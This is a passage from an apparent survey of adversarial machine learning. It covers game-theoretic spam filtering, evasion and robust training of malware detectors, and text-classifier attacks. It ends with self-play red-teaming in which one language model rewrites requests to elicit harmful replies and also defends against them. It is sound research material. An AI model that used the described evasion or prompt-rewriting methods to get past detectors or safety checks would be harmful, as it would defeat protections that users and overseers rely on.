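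Learning is still possible if the learner may output a classifier from outside the class, such as a vote among several classifiers in the class. Montasser and colleagues prove this for every transformation set and every class with a finite VC dimension. The number of examples needed is sometimes exponential in that dimension, and *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) still states the result in this form.

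The negative result doesn't apply to the deletion game. If the attacker can turn each example into k versions, his success on m examples depends only on how the classifier labels the mk versions. A standard counting result shows that a class of VC dimension D can label mk points in at most (2.718mk/D)^D ways. The class can produce every pattern of attack success and failure on the m examples only if this bound is at least 2^m, which limits m. Montasser and colleagues note that when this limit is finite, choosing the classifier with the fewest worst-case training mistakes is enough for learning, and that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the limit.

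With 57 features and 10 deletions, k is about 43 billion, but the upper bound on m depends on k only through its logarithm and is about 2,400. A linear filter can therefore learn to withstand deletion while remaining linear. The same holds for rescaling, where only the two limits l and u matter, and for inserting a limited number of words. But 2,400 is more than the 2,300 examples in the table, so this argument gives no useful guarantee for a training set of that size. Dekel and Shamir's bound does better because it accounts for the margins.

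The guarantee also applies to a learner that minimizes the number of worst-case mistakes, which is a hard combinatorial problem. FDROP minimizes the hinge loss instead and may produce a different filter.

*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (2022) gives a lower bound on the expected error of learners whose training examples are mixed with all their transformed copies.

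### Attackers who leave the set

All of these guarantees for new data assume that the original messages, before the attacker edits them, come from the same source as the training set and are independent of each other. The competition mail doesn't meet this condition, because the test messages came from other people's inboxes. FDROP still did well on that mail in experiments, but none of the bounds predicts this result.

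The guarantees also require the attacker to stay within the transformation set, and a small step outside it can void them. In the spam-sized problem from the table, a training message that meets every requirement of the bound for the linear program has an intact margin of at least 1.21. Its margin stays positive after the deletion of any ten words, which is more than a sixth of the vocabulary. Adding one new word lowers the intact margin by at most 1, so the filter still classifies the message correctly. Adding two can lower it by 2, which may be enough to get a spam message through.

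More data of the same kind won't make the bound cover insertions. As the training set grows, the bound approaches the share of messages on which permitted deletions succeed. The learner can also train against insertions, but this requires a new proof for the larger set of attacks, and fewer training messages will keep the required margin.

The bounds also describe averages. The filter's owner can't tell from a risk of at most 13% which messages are vulnerable, and a spammer can send the same vulnerable message a million times. The owner needs a certificate to get a guarantee about a particular message.

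## When the attacker's gain is not the learner's loss

A spammer gains when his own mail arrives, but not when the filter blocks legitimate mail, and he loses something with every edit that makes his offer less persuasive. A zero-sum game instead assumes that the attacker profits from every mistake the filter makes. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, call the minimax assumption "overly pessimistic" when the two players' objectives are not exact opposites.

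An invented example shows how this pessimism can hurt the learner. A learner chooses between a simple filter and a strict one that also blocks 20 legitimate messages. The learner's loss is the number of spam messages delivered plus the number of legitimate messages blocked. A spammer earns 1 for each spam message delivered and can pay 22 to edit his whole batch beforehand.

| | Spammer edits the batch | Spammer sends it unedited |
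|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | 40 delivered: learner's cost 40, spammer's profit 18 | 10 delivered: cost 10, profit 10 |
| Strict filter | 25 delivered: cost 45, profit 3 | 5 delivered: cost 25, profit 5 |

A minimax learner compares the worst-case losses, 40 for the simple filter and 45 for the strict one, and installs the simple filter. The spammer edits his batch, and the learner's loss is 40. A learner who knows the spammer's costs can announce the strict filter instead. Editing would then deliver only 20 more messages, which isn't worth the editing cost of 22, so the spammer leaves the batch alone and the learner's loss is 25.

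The learner does better here by committing to a filter before the spammer moves. If both players choose at once, the simple filter gives the learner a lower loss whatever the spammer does, so the learner installs it and its loss is 40 again, 15 more than if it had committed first. In a zero-sum game, committing first never improves on the equilibrium, and it can hurt a player who doesn't randomize, as it did with the "pills" and "free" filters in the first section.

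### A spammer who counts his costs

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues designed, only spam is altered. The spammer gains a fixed amount when the filter lets one of his messages through, and loses some amount for each feature he changes, which can depend on the feature's old and new values. The learner receives a payoff for each kind of right or wrong decision, and measuring a feature may reduce its total payoff.

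The spammer's best reply is to find the set of changes that gets a message past the filter with the least loss to himself. He makes the changes if that loss is smaller than his gain from delivery, and otherwise sends the message as it is.

The invented filter has weights of 1.5 for "pills", 0.5 for "free", −1 for "meeting" and −2 for "thesis", and records only whether a word is present. A message with "pills" and "free" scores 2, and the spammer needs a score of 0 or less. In this example, he loses 2 by misspelling "pills", 1 by adding "meeting" and 2.5 by adding "thesis". Adding "meeting" lowers the score most per unit lost, but only to 1, and adding "thesis" as well would bring his total loss to 3.5. Adding only "thesis" lowers the score to 0 for a loss of 2.5. He does this if delivery is worth 5 to him, but if it is worth 2, he sends the message unedited and the filter blocks it.

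This is again a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Dalvi and colleagues round the scores to whole units, then go through the features one by one and record the minimum-cost way to lower the score by each amount. This spammer stops as soon as the message gets through, whereas FDROP's attacker would push the margin as low as his limit allows.

### The filter that expects a disguise

Dalvi and colleagues build these edits into a naive Bayes filter by adjusting how probable it considers each message among spam. The probability of receiving x′ from a spammer becomes

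P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam),

where the sum is over all the original messages x that he would turn into x′. It includes x′ itself only if he would send that message unchanged.

Suppose that half of all mail is spam and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In the original mail, 2% of spam messages and 0.27% of legitimate ones contain just "pills" and "free", while 0.01% of each contain those two words and "thesis". An ordinary filter rates a message with all three words as equally likely to be spam or legitimate, which gives no grounds for blocking it. The adjusted filter assumes that the spammer adds "thesis" to spam containing just the other two words, so it raises the share of spam with all three from 0.01% to 2.01% and blocks the message.

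There are usually too many possible originals to check. Dalvi and colleagues prove a shortcut that applies when making a change directly never costs more than making it in steps. If the spammer would make several changes to reach x′, he would also reach x′ from any version that needs only some of those changes. Adding up the originals that are one change away therefore gives a lower bound on the total for all edited messages, and this bound worked well in practice.

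They tested both filters on Ling-Spam, which contains 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The spammer gained 20 for each spam message delivered and lost 1 for each word added or replaced with a synonym. In another version, the spammer instead lost 0.1 for each added character. The table shows the results when the learner's penalty for blocking a legitimate message is ten times its penalty for missing a spam message.

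| Attack | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by adjusted filter | Legitimate mail blocked (ordinary, adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported | 2, not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 2, 0 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 94 | 2, 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2, 1 |

When spammers add words, the adjustment restores the filter's original performance and removes its two mistakes on legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer is unlikely to send a message unaltered, so an obviously spam-like message is probably legitimate.

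That inference makes the filter vulnerable to unedited spam. The adjusted filter is built on the assumption that a spammer would have added "thesis" to the message with "pills" and "free", so it gives the unedited message a probability of zero among spam and lets it through. In the test with added words, the ordinary filter caught 387 spam messages before the attack, and the spammer had the means to disguise all of them. By the formula, the adjusted filter would let all 387 through if he left them unedited. Dalvi and colleagues report the adjusted filter's errors only on edited mail.

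The adjusted filter is the best reply to one predicted attack, which is itself the best reply to a filter that expects no attack, so the two strategies don't form an equilibrium. Dalvi and colleagues considered an equilibrium generally intractable to compute, because the number of possible classifiers and editing plans is doubly exponential in the number of features. When they ran the game for many rounds, the learner's average payoff alternated between two values. Words the spammer added became signs of spam, so he stopped adding them, and they became useful to him again.

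### Both players move at once

Brückner and colleagues look for the equilibrium directly. Their second player stands for everyone who sends mail, whether spam or legitimate. The sender changes each training message xᵢ to x′ᵢ while the learner chooses the weights, and neither sees the other's move. In their main version, Nash logistic regression, with all messages counted equally, the learner minimizes

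(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·x′ᵢ))) + (ρ_L/2)‖w‖²

and the sender minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(w·x′ᵢ)) + (ρ_S/2n) Σᵢ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖².

In the objective that the sender minimizes, the first term grows with the score, because senders of spam and of legitimate mail both want their messages delivered. The second term penalizes large edits, with weight ρ_S. The two players have the same loss on legitimate messages, since both want a low score, and they disagree only about spam.

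This game has an equilibrium without randomization if both players choose from bounded, convex sets. The sender minimizes a convex cost, so he has a single best reply and no reason to randomize. FDROP's attacker, by contrast, maximizes a convex loss.

Uniqueness matters too. If there are two equilibria and each player follows a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, gave conditions for a unique equilibrium, but Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof. Apart from a technical condition on how the editing costs combine, the corrected theorem has two main requirements:

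- The two losses have the same curvature at every score. The logistic losses meet this condition because on spam they differ only by the score itself, which is linear.
- The penalties are strong enough. For the version above, ρ_L × ρ_S ≥ 1 is sufficient.

If the attacker's penalty for editing falls to a quarter, the learner needs a penalty four times as large on the weights to keep the guarantee. In trials, breaking the second condition by a factor of up to 4 made no difference, but with larger violations some runs failed to converge or approached different equilibria. The theorem doesn't cover the hinge loss, because it has a kink. For their Nash support vector machine, Brückner and colleagues replace it with a similar loss that curves smoothly around zero.

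The equilibrium weights were tested on mail from an email service provider, with and without a simulated sender's equilibrium edits. The score was the F-measure, the harmonic mean of the share of blocked messages that are spam and the share of spam that the filter blocks. The edits lowered ordinary logistic regression's score from 0.957 to 0.912. The Nash version scored 0.924 without the edits and 0.925 with them, so it was about 0.01 better than ordinary regression under attack and about 0.03 worse otherwise.

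The penalty for editing, ρ_S, was hard to estimate. Brückner and colleagues tried to tune it on mail newer than the training data, but it had almost no effect on accuracy there, although it did affect accuracy on the later test mail. They used a fixed value instead. A game with realistic payoffs therefore needs a parameter that a filter's owner may be unable to measure.

### The spammer sees the filter

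The assumption that both players move at once fails if the spammer can send test messages, as Lowd and Meek's attackers did. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, warn that the learner may then be unwise to play the Nash equilibrium. They study a Stackelberg game, in which the learner first commits to its weights and the spammer, knowing them, makes the edits that minimize his own costs.

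The calculation is simplest if the sender's loss is the score itself. Each unit of reduction in the score then helps him equally, so he moves every message by −w/ρ_S, which lowers its score by ‖w‖²/ρ_S. For the invented filter, ‖w‖² = 7.5, so with ρ_S = 10 every score falls by 0.75. To have a margin of 1 after the edit, a spam message needs a margin of 1.75 before it, while a legitimate message needs only 0.25, because its sender's edits help the filter.

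In a zero-sum game, an attacker with the same power would raise the scores of legitimate messages by 0.75, so both classes would need a margin of 1.75. In this case, the zero-sum game is therefore pessimistic only in how it treats legitimate mail. Brückner and Scheffer show that the non-zero-sum version is equivalent to an older method, the SVM with uneven margins, which requires a larger margin for one class than for the other.

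If the sender's loss is logistic, he gains less from lowering a score that is already low, so he hardly changes messages that are certain to get through. If his loss is instead the negative of the learner's hinge loss, the game is zero-sum and reduces to the invariance-trained SVM of Teo and colleagues.

The more realistic payoffs make training harder. In the linear case, the loss on a legitimate message contains −‖w‖²/ρ_S, which isn't convex in the weights. Standard solvers can still find a solution, but it may be only locally optimal, whereas solving FDROP's quadratic program always gives the global optimum.

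### How the invariance-trained SVM did on spam

Both groups tested an invariance-trained SVM. The 2011 study used FSCALE, and the 2012 study used FDROP with K = 25 and deletions from spam only. Each method trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of an email collection, with 20 repetitions, and classified the later mail in chronological order. Four collections with 20 batches each gave 80 comparisons between any two methods. The table shows the number of batches on which the invariance-trained SVM had a significantly higher or lower F-measure than the other method.

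| Rival | FSCALE, 2011 (wins–losses) | FDROP, 2012 (wins–losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 64–2 | 20–30 |
| Logistic regression | 41–3 | 29–19 |
| Nash logistic regression | 6–40 | 5–57 |
| Nash SVM | not tested | 3–57 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case loss | 39–10 | not tested |
| Stackelberg, linear loss | 20–23 | not tested |
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | 18–30 | not tested |

The Nash methods clearly beat both versions of the invariance-trained SVM. FSCALE performed about as well as the linear Stackelberg game and somewhat worse than the logistic one. FDROP did worse than the ordinary SVM, although Brückner and colleagues rank it higher in their text.

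These counts depend on more than the attacker's payoff. On the service provider's mail, the sender in Nash logistic regression added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and deleted 31.2. FDROP's attacker deleted 24.8 and couldn't add any. The Nash filter therefore trained against insertion as well as deletion, which might explain its lead even if the payoffs made no difference.

Comparing the Stackelberg games is the best test of the payoff's effect, because they all gave the learner a logistic loss and limited the sender by the squared distance of the edits. The version with the sender's own logistic loss beat the worst-case version by 48 to 9, and the linear version beat it by 46 to 17. This is good evidence that the zero-sum assumption can reduce accuracy. But FSCALE also beat the worst-case version, by 39 to 10, even though both games are zero-sum, so the choice of permitted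 edits seems to matter about as much as the payoff.

The exact counts may be unreliable. On the same four collections, logistic regression beat the ordinary SVM 44 to 6 in the 2011 study but lost 40 to 2 in the 2012 study. The two studies tuned their methods differently, which may also have affected the invariance-trained SVM. Brückner and Scheffer also say they trained all the methods on combinations of words instead of single words. If that includes FSCALE, its attacker wasn't rescaling word counts.

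The Nash methods had their greatest advantage with small and medium training sets. One of the two algorithms for finding the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. The spam in the test data came from real senders, who were reacting to the filters of their day and not to the filters being compared.

### What the worst case guarantees

Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis, in their chapter of the book edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, argue that training against the worst case makes the classifier robust to any strategy the adversary might follow. A bound on the loss from the worst permitted edit also covers every other permitted edit. The learner therefore doesn't need to know whether it faces a spammer who wants sales, a vandal who wants chaos or a sender who edits nothing.

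In the example with the simple and strict filters, announcing the strict filter is the right choice if editing costs the spammer between 20 and 30. If he finds a tool that does it for 15, he edits his batch against the strict filter too, and the learner's cost is 45, whereas the minimax choice never costs the learner more than 40. The same weakness is more serious in Dalvi and colleagues' adjusted filter, because a spammer can defeat it by doing less than it was designed to counter.

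Knowing what the attacker gains and loses is still useful, because it can define the permitted set. A spammer who gains 20 from a delivered message and loses 1 for each word he adds has no reason to add more than 20 words, so the learner can train against every insertion of up to 20 words without predicting which ones he will choose. The learner needs only a rough upper limit on his gain and a lower limit on his loss per word.

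With such a set of allowed edits, the zero-sum game doesn't overestimate the spam that gets through a given filter. A spammer who knows the filter and decides about each message separately delivers exactly the messages that some allowed edit can get past it. An attacker who lowers every score as far as the same set allows delivers the same messages. He may edit them more than he needs to, but this doesn't increase the number of mistakes the filter makes.

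The learner can also avoid pessimism about legitimate mail, because the set of allowed edits can differ from one example to the next. The learner can allow edits to spam and none to legitimate messages, as in the insertion game.

The zero-sum game is still pessimistic in one way, because a permitted set of edits that is fixed in advance can't represent deterrence. In the example with the two filters, the spammer decides whether to edit a whole batch, and editing is profitable only if enough additional messages get through. The strict filter deters him even though he could afford the edits. A learner who wants to use deterrence therefore has to estimate the spammer's profits.

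### Maximizing the loss or the number of mistakes

A mismatch between the players can also come from the choice of loss. The learner's ultimate goal is to make few mistakes, but the attacker in adversarial training maximizes a surrogate loss, such as the hinge or logistic loss, which is easier to optimize than a count of errors. If the edit that raises the loss most isn't the one that causes a mistake, the learner trains against the wrong attack. One could then argue that the game shouldn't be zero-sum, and that the attacker should try to cause mistakes while the learner minimizes the surrogate.

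The attacker's gain can differ from the learner's loss when there are three or more labels. Suppose the correct label is A and the attacker has two possible edits. The logistic loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives A.

| Edit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Logistic loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.03 | A |
| Second | 1 | 1.1 | −5 | 0.75 | B |

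An attacker who maximizes the loss chooses the first edit, and the classifier still gives the right answer, although the second edit would have caused a mistake. Anyone who measured robustness by counting mistakes under the loss-maximizing attack would wrongly conclude that this input was safe.

The worst-case loss is still an upper bound in this example. Any mistake has a logistic loss of at least 0.69, so if the learner reduces the largest loss over all permitted edits to below 0.69, no permitted edit can cause a mistake. The bound holds only if the attacker finds the true maximum, which is often impossible for a neural network.

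With two labels and a single score, the mismatch disappears. The hinge loss, the logistic loss and the 0–1 loss are all functions of the margin that never increase as the margin grows. If φ is any such function, then

max over s in S of φ(y(w·s(x))) = φ(min over s in S of y(w·s(x))).

The edit that minimizes the margin therefore maximizes all three losses. If any permitted edit causes a mistake, this one does, though others may too. It is also easy to find for a linear classifier. In the deletion game, the attacker removes the K features that contribute most to the margin, whether he wants to maximize the hinge loss or the number of errors. A spam message's margin is lowest when its score is lowest, so the same deletions give the spammer his best chance of delivery.

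This argument assumes that the attacker edits each message separately. If he must delete the same features from every message, maximizing the hinge loss can conflict with causing the most mistakes. Suppose one deletion leaves two spam messages with margins of −0.1 each, and another leaves them with −3 and 1. The total hinge loss is 2.2 in the first case and 4 in the second. An attacker who maximizes the loss chooses the second deletion and causes one mistake, although the first would have caused two.

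The learner faces the same conflict between hinge loss and error count even when the attacker doesn't. If one filter has worst-case margins of −0.1 and −0.1 on these messages and another has −3 and 1, the first has the lower hinge loss but makes twice as many mistakes. Giving FDROP's attacker a different payoff wouldn't correct this, because he already makes the edits that an error-counting attacker would make.

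## Neural networks trained against edits to programs and text

An attacker facing a linear classifier can find the worst edit by sorting the possible changes by their effect on the margin, because each effect stays the same whatever else he changes. A neural network passes its input through several layers of simple units, so the effect of one change can depend on all the others. The attacker has to search for the worst edit and may miss it.

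### An attacker who has to search

Suppose a small network gives a spam message the score

2 − 3 max(0, m + t − 1),

where m is 1 if the message contains "meeting" and t is 1 if it contains "thesis". A message with neither word scores 2. Adding either word alone changes nothing, but adding both lowers the score to −1 and gets the message past the filter. An attacker who tries one word at a time finds no harmful edit, so he puts the worst-case hinge loss at 0 when it is really 2. A learner who trains against him has no reason to correct the network.

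Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the game for neural networks in a form that later malware studies adopted. The learner solves

min over θ of the average of { max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) },

where θ stands for all the network's weights, δ is the change to the input and L is the loss. This is the same average worst-case loss as before, with a network in place of the linear classifier. Attacking the network is the inner problem, the maximization over δ, and training it is the outer one.

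Their attacker worked on images and could change every pixel by a small amount. He started from a random permitted image, used the gradient to see which way to move each pixel to raise the loss, took a small step, pulled back any pixel that had moved too far, and repeated. This method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The learner then updated the weights on the altered images. If the attacker has found a true maximum, the update points in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, as in the stochastic method of Teo and colleagues. If he hasn't, it may not. (He also maximizes the loss instead of the number of mistakes, which makes no difference with two labels and a single score, as the previous section explained.)

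To check how much PGD might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around the same image. The runs ended at many different images with nearly equal losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with far higher loss could exist. Their trained networks classified more than 89% of MNIST digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, though a better search could only lower these figures.

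A gradient search can miss a harmful edit that depends on many words together. In the spam example, if the attacker may use fractional values for words during the search, half of all random starting points have m + t above 1, and from there the gradient leads him to add both words. If the network instead reacted only to ten particular words together, through a unit max(0, sum − 9), only about one random start in 3.6 million would have a useful gradient, and 100,000 starts would probably all miss the edit.

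### Malware that can only grow

Malware authors can add to a program more easily than they can remove from it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that standard tools add sections to a program automatically, whereas removing an imported library function requires the source code, which people who buy their malware may not have. Removing something can also break the program.

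Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, turned this into an insertion-only game. They described each Windows program by 22,761 features, one for each system function that programs in their collection called. A feature is 1 if the program contains the call and 0 otherwise. The transformation set is

S(x) = all vectors x′ of zeros and ones with x′_j ≥ x_j for every feature j.

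The attacker can therefore add any calls he likes but can't remove any. A program with 100 of the calls has 2^22,661 permitted versions. As in the insertion game for spam, he changes only the malicious examples.

To find the most harmful additions, Al-Dujaili and colleagues tried four search methods, each with 50 steps:

- Fixed rounding treats the features as numbers between 0 and 1 and moves each by 0.02 per step in the direction that raises the loss. At the end, it adds every call whose value is above a fixed threshold.
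- Random rounding does the same but draws a separate random threshold for each call.
- Bit gradient ascent adds many calls per step, namely all those whose gradient is at least the root mean square of the gradients.
- Bit coordinate ascent adds only the call with the largest gradient in each step.

They trained a network with three hidden layers against each method, using 22,800 programs, half of them malware. They attacked every network with every method, and with an older method by Grosse and colleagues that raises the network's output for the "harmless" label. The table shows the percentage of malware in the test set that evaded detection.

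| Network trained against | No edits | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Many calls per step | One call per step | Grosse's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Random rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Many calls per step | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
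| One call per step | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Grosse's method | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

The network trained against an attacker that adds one call per step looks robust when tested with that attacker, whose evasion rate is 7.9%. Fixed rounding, which uses edits from the same transformation set, raises the rate to 99.5%. Training therefore minimized a loss far below the true worst case, probably because the training attacker could add at most 50 calls in 50 steps, while the rounding methods could add thousands.

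Random rounding gave the best protection, but 35% of malware still evaded that network under Grosse's method, so the worst possible attack would succeed at least that often. Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute the protection to the variety of random rounding's edits. The network trained this way was trained on about four times as many different malware vectors as one trained without an attacker, whereas adding one call per step added almost no variety. Training with random rounding also raised false alarms from 8.2% to 11.8% of harmless programs.

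A network that detects malware well can still be evaded by adding features. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) trace this weakness in *More Is Never Less* to the first layer, which sums contributions from every feature, as a linear classifier does. Harmless features can therefore cancel the evidence of malicious ones. To fix this, they propose a monotone model, a type covered in the next section.

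### Subtrees of a PDF file

PDF files also carry malware, and attackers can often delete parts of a file without breaking the attack. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore trained classifiers against deletion as well as insertion. A PDF is a tree of objects, such as pages and metadata. They used 3,514 features, each recording whether the file contains an object at a particular path from the root.

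FDROP's budget K would fit this data badly, because a malware author who pastes in pages from a harmless document can change more than a thousand features at once. Chen and colleagues instead count how many of the 42 subtrees directly below the root the attacker changes. Within each of those subtrees, he may insert or delete anything. Insertion below "Pages" can affect 1,195 features, which gives 2^1,195 possible inputs, whereas a change to the metadata affects at most 4 features.

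Their training computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of searching for the worst edit. It gives every feature a range of possible values and works out, layer by layer, the range of the network's output. In the spam example, m and t both range from 0 to 1, so m + t − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and the score lies between −1 and 2. The lower end is the score that the one-word attacker missed. The bound is exact here. In larger networks it usually overestimates the worst-case loss, but it never underestimates it. The learner minimizes the sum of the ordinary loss and this bound.

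The next table gives verified accuracy, the percentage of malicious test files that the network provably detects after every permitted edit. The second network trained on a list of edits that insert or delete whole subtrees, and the last two trained with bounds.

| Training | False alarms | Delete in one subtree | Insert in one | Delete in two | Insert in all 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07 | 90.25 | 0 | 49.82 | 0 |
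| Edited examples, one subtree | 0.15 | 98.51 | 0 | 87.47 | 0 |
| Bounds, one subtree | 0.56 | 99.68 | 91.86 | 85.28 | 0 |
| Bounds, one subtree and unlimited insertion | 1.89 | 99.03 | 99.00 | 58.58 | 88.99 |

A verified accuracy of 0 means that the method could not prove the network robust on any example, not that every attack succeeds. When a gradient attacker inserted objects in one subtree, the network trained on edited examples still detected 84.6% of the malware. Its true worst-case accuracy is therefore between 0 and 84.6%.

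The same attacker also did worse when he could insert into all 42 subtrees, with the network detecting 94.7% of the malware. He could have repeated the edits that had worked in a single subtree, so the detection rate under the strongest attack can't be above 84.6%. His search therefore understated the damage by at least 10 points.

Protection against insertion caused more false alarms than protection against deletion. On 10,000 harmless files, the network in the last row would raise 189 false alarms and the ordinary one 7. Chen and colleagues report that earlier attempts to train malware detectors on altered malware produced false alarm rates as high as 67% and 85%. They attribute these rates to unlimited edits, which make malware look like harmless files, and they limit the number of subtrees edited to reduce the overlap between the two.

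### Altered vectors and working files

An attacker needs a working file, but many studies alter only the file's feature vector. A vector with a few entries changed may correspond to no program, or to one that no longer does any harm. Security researchers distinguish feature-space attacks, which change the vector, from problem-space attacks, which change the file itself.

Chen and colleagues found that a gradient attack with no limits on its edits reduced accuracy to an average of 0.62% on altered vectors. When they converted these vectors into PDF files, accuracy was 94.25%, because the edits had often destroyed what made the file malicious. Another attack, which solved an optimization problem exactly, evaded a set of monotone detectors on every test vector, but none of the resulting files remained malicious.

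Attackers who edited real files did much better. One changed PDFs at random, kept the changes that lowered the detector's score, and ran each file on an isolated computer to check that it was still malicious. Every file this attacker started from eventually evaded the network trained with bounds on edits to one subtree, though this took changes to up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. Another attacker put malicious content into harmless PDFs, a change that none of the permitted edits covered. The subtree-trained network missed all 250 of these files, and the one also trained against unlimited insertion missed about half.

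Feature-space tests can therefore be too harsh, because they include files that don't work, or too lenient, because a real file can change in ways that the permitted set leaves out. Training against unrealistic changes can still protect against real files, as it did in work by Tong and colleagues that Chen and colleagues cite. But *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that training against small numerical changes to the input did not consistently help against MalGuise, an attack that edits the program. Allowing larger changes during training did not reliably help either. Training against MalGuise gave no protection against the numerical changes.

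Recent evaluations therefore test altered feature vectors and altered apps separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors with a separate track for each. In both tracks, the attacker could change at most 100 features, and the organizers tested a detector's robustness only if its false alarm rate was 1% or lower. Without the limit on false alarms, an entrant could win by labeling nearly every app as malware.

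### Android detectors in 2026

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test with working apps. The attacker adds pieces of code from harmless Android apps to malware without changing the malware's behaviour. It uses reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards, to decide which pieces to add and when to test the result on a detector. Even when the detector returned only "malware" or "harmless", an average of 78.8% of the malware evaded it within 20 attempts, across 1,764 combinations of the detector used for training and the detector attacked.

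McFadden and colleagues then trained seven detectors, from linear SVMs to neural networks, over 15 rounds of attack and retraining. They compared this learned attacker with an older greedy attacker that optimizes each app separately. Both attackers had full access to the detector for this test. The table shows the average percentage of malware that still evaded the trained detectors.

| Detectors trained against | Tested by the learned attacker | Tested by the greedy attacker |
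|---|---|---|
| Learned attacker | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| Greedy attacker | 62.4 | 35.6 |

Detectors trained against the greedy attacker remained easy to evade because it kept choosing the same few pieces of code. The learned attacker tried many combinations while it was still learning, so the detectors saw more of the permitted combinations. Al-Dujaili and colleagues had found the same advantage for random rounding. Individual results varied widely around the averages, however, and one neural network trained against the learned attacker still missed 51.2% of malware modified by the greedy one.

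In a further experiment, both sides had only half of the code pieces during training. The share of malware that evaded the detectors trained against the learned attacker was 8.7% when the attacker was limited to that half, and 91.3% when the attacker could also use the other half. Every edit still added harmless code, so the detectors had apparently learned to discount particular pieces of code and not additions in general. Their owner would have to retrain them whenever attackers found new code to add, which was also Lowd and Meek's remedy for good-word attacks.

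Making detectors robust to these edits initially reduced their accuracy on unaltered apps. In the first month after training, their average F-measure was 74.8%, compared with 80.4% for ordinarily trained detectors. Over three years, their average was slightly higher (29.5% against 26.7%), but both kinds of detector became poor as apps changed.

Monthly updates with 400 newly labelled apps raised the three-year figure to 47.9% but weakened the protection against evasion. An attacker who never changed strategy got 0.1% of malware past the hardened detectors when they were not updated, and 19.4% when they were. Including altered malware in the updates cut that attacker's evasion rate to 0.6% and kept the F-measure at 49%. An attacker who learned against the updated detectors would presumably do better.

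Windows programs provide weaker evidence in the same direction. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that adding correctly labelled altered programs to the training data lowered evasion rates on two datasets. Herzog and colleagues report that no attack from five families evaded their monotone Android detector, but those attacks only added content. They did not test removing or disguising existing code, although both are feasible.

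### Words and characters in order

In a bag of words, inserting or deleting a word only changes a count. Most neural text classifiers read words or characters in order, so the effect of an added word also depends on its position. The attacker's budget is often a limit on the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. A message of 100 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, allows about 5,400 single-character edits and roughly 15 million pairs of them. The learner has to attack every message many times during training, so it can't try them all.

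One shortcut is to use the gradient to choose which edits to test. According to *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a method called HotFlip introduced this for characters and words. The attacker uses the gradient to estimate how much each replacement would change the classifier's loss, then tests only the most promising ones. The estimate is reliable for very small changes, but a letter can't change by a small amount, so the attacker may again miss the most damaging edit.

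*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trains the text-processing part of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, on edited sentences, testing several edited versions of each sentence at a time. Changing a single character can turn one word into another, and a program that draws pictures from text should then draw a different object. The training therefore excludes some edits that would change the meaning, and this restriction proved especially useful.

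Training on character edits need not help against an attacker who adds whole passages. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examines this kind of transfer for models that rank search results and for reward models, which score the replies of language models. Its attackers insert, delete and swap characters, do the same with words, replace words with plausible alternatives, or insert new text. (Another approach deletes parts of the text at random, as *AdaptDel* (2025) does at a rate that depends on the text's length, and yields the proofs that the next section explains.)

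### Language models that play both sides

A language model writes a reply instead of choosing a label, and users can send it any prompt. The designer of a game for such a model can't list the permitted edits, so a second model has to find the harmful prompts. In Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one model plays both parts. As the attacker it rewrites a given request, and as the defender it replies to the result. A separate judge model gives the exchange a score r between −1 and 1, and the two players solve

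min over attackers of max over defenders of the average of r(prompt, reply).

Their theorem says that if the players reach an equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt has a score of at least zero, which they define as safe. It assumes that a plain refusal scores exactly zero. The argument is short:

1. By refusing every prompt, the defender can always get zero, so its average score at an equilibrium is at least zero.
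2. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the average below zero.
3. He would then gain by changing his strategy, so the players weren't at an equilibrium.

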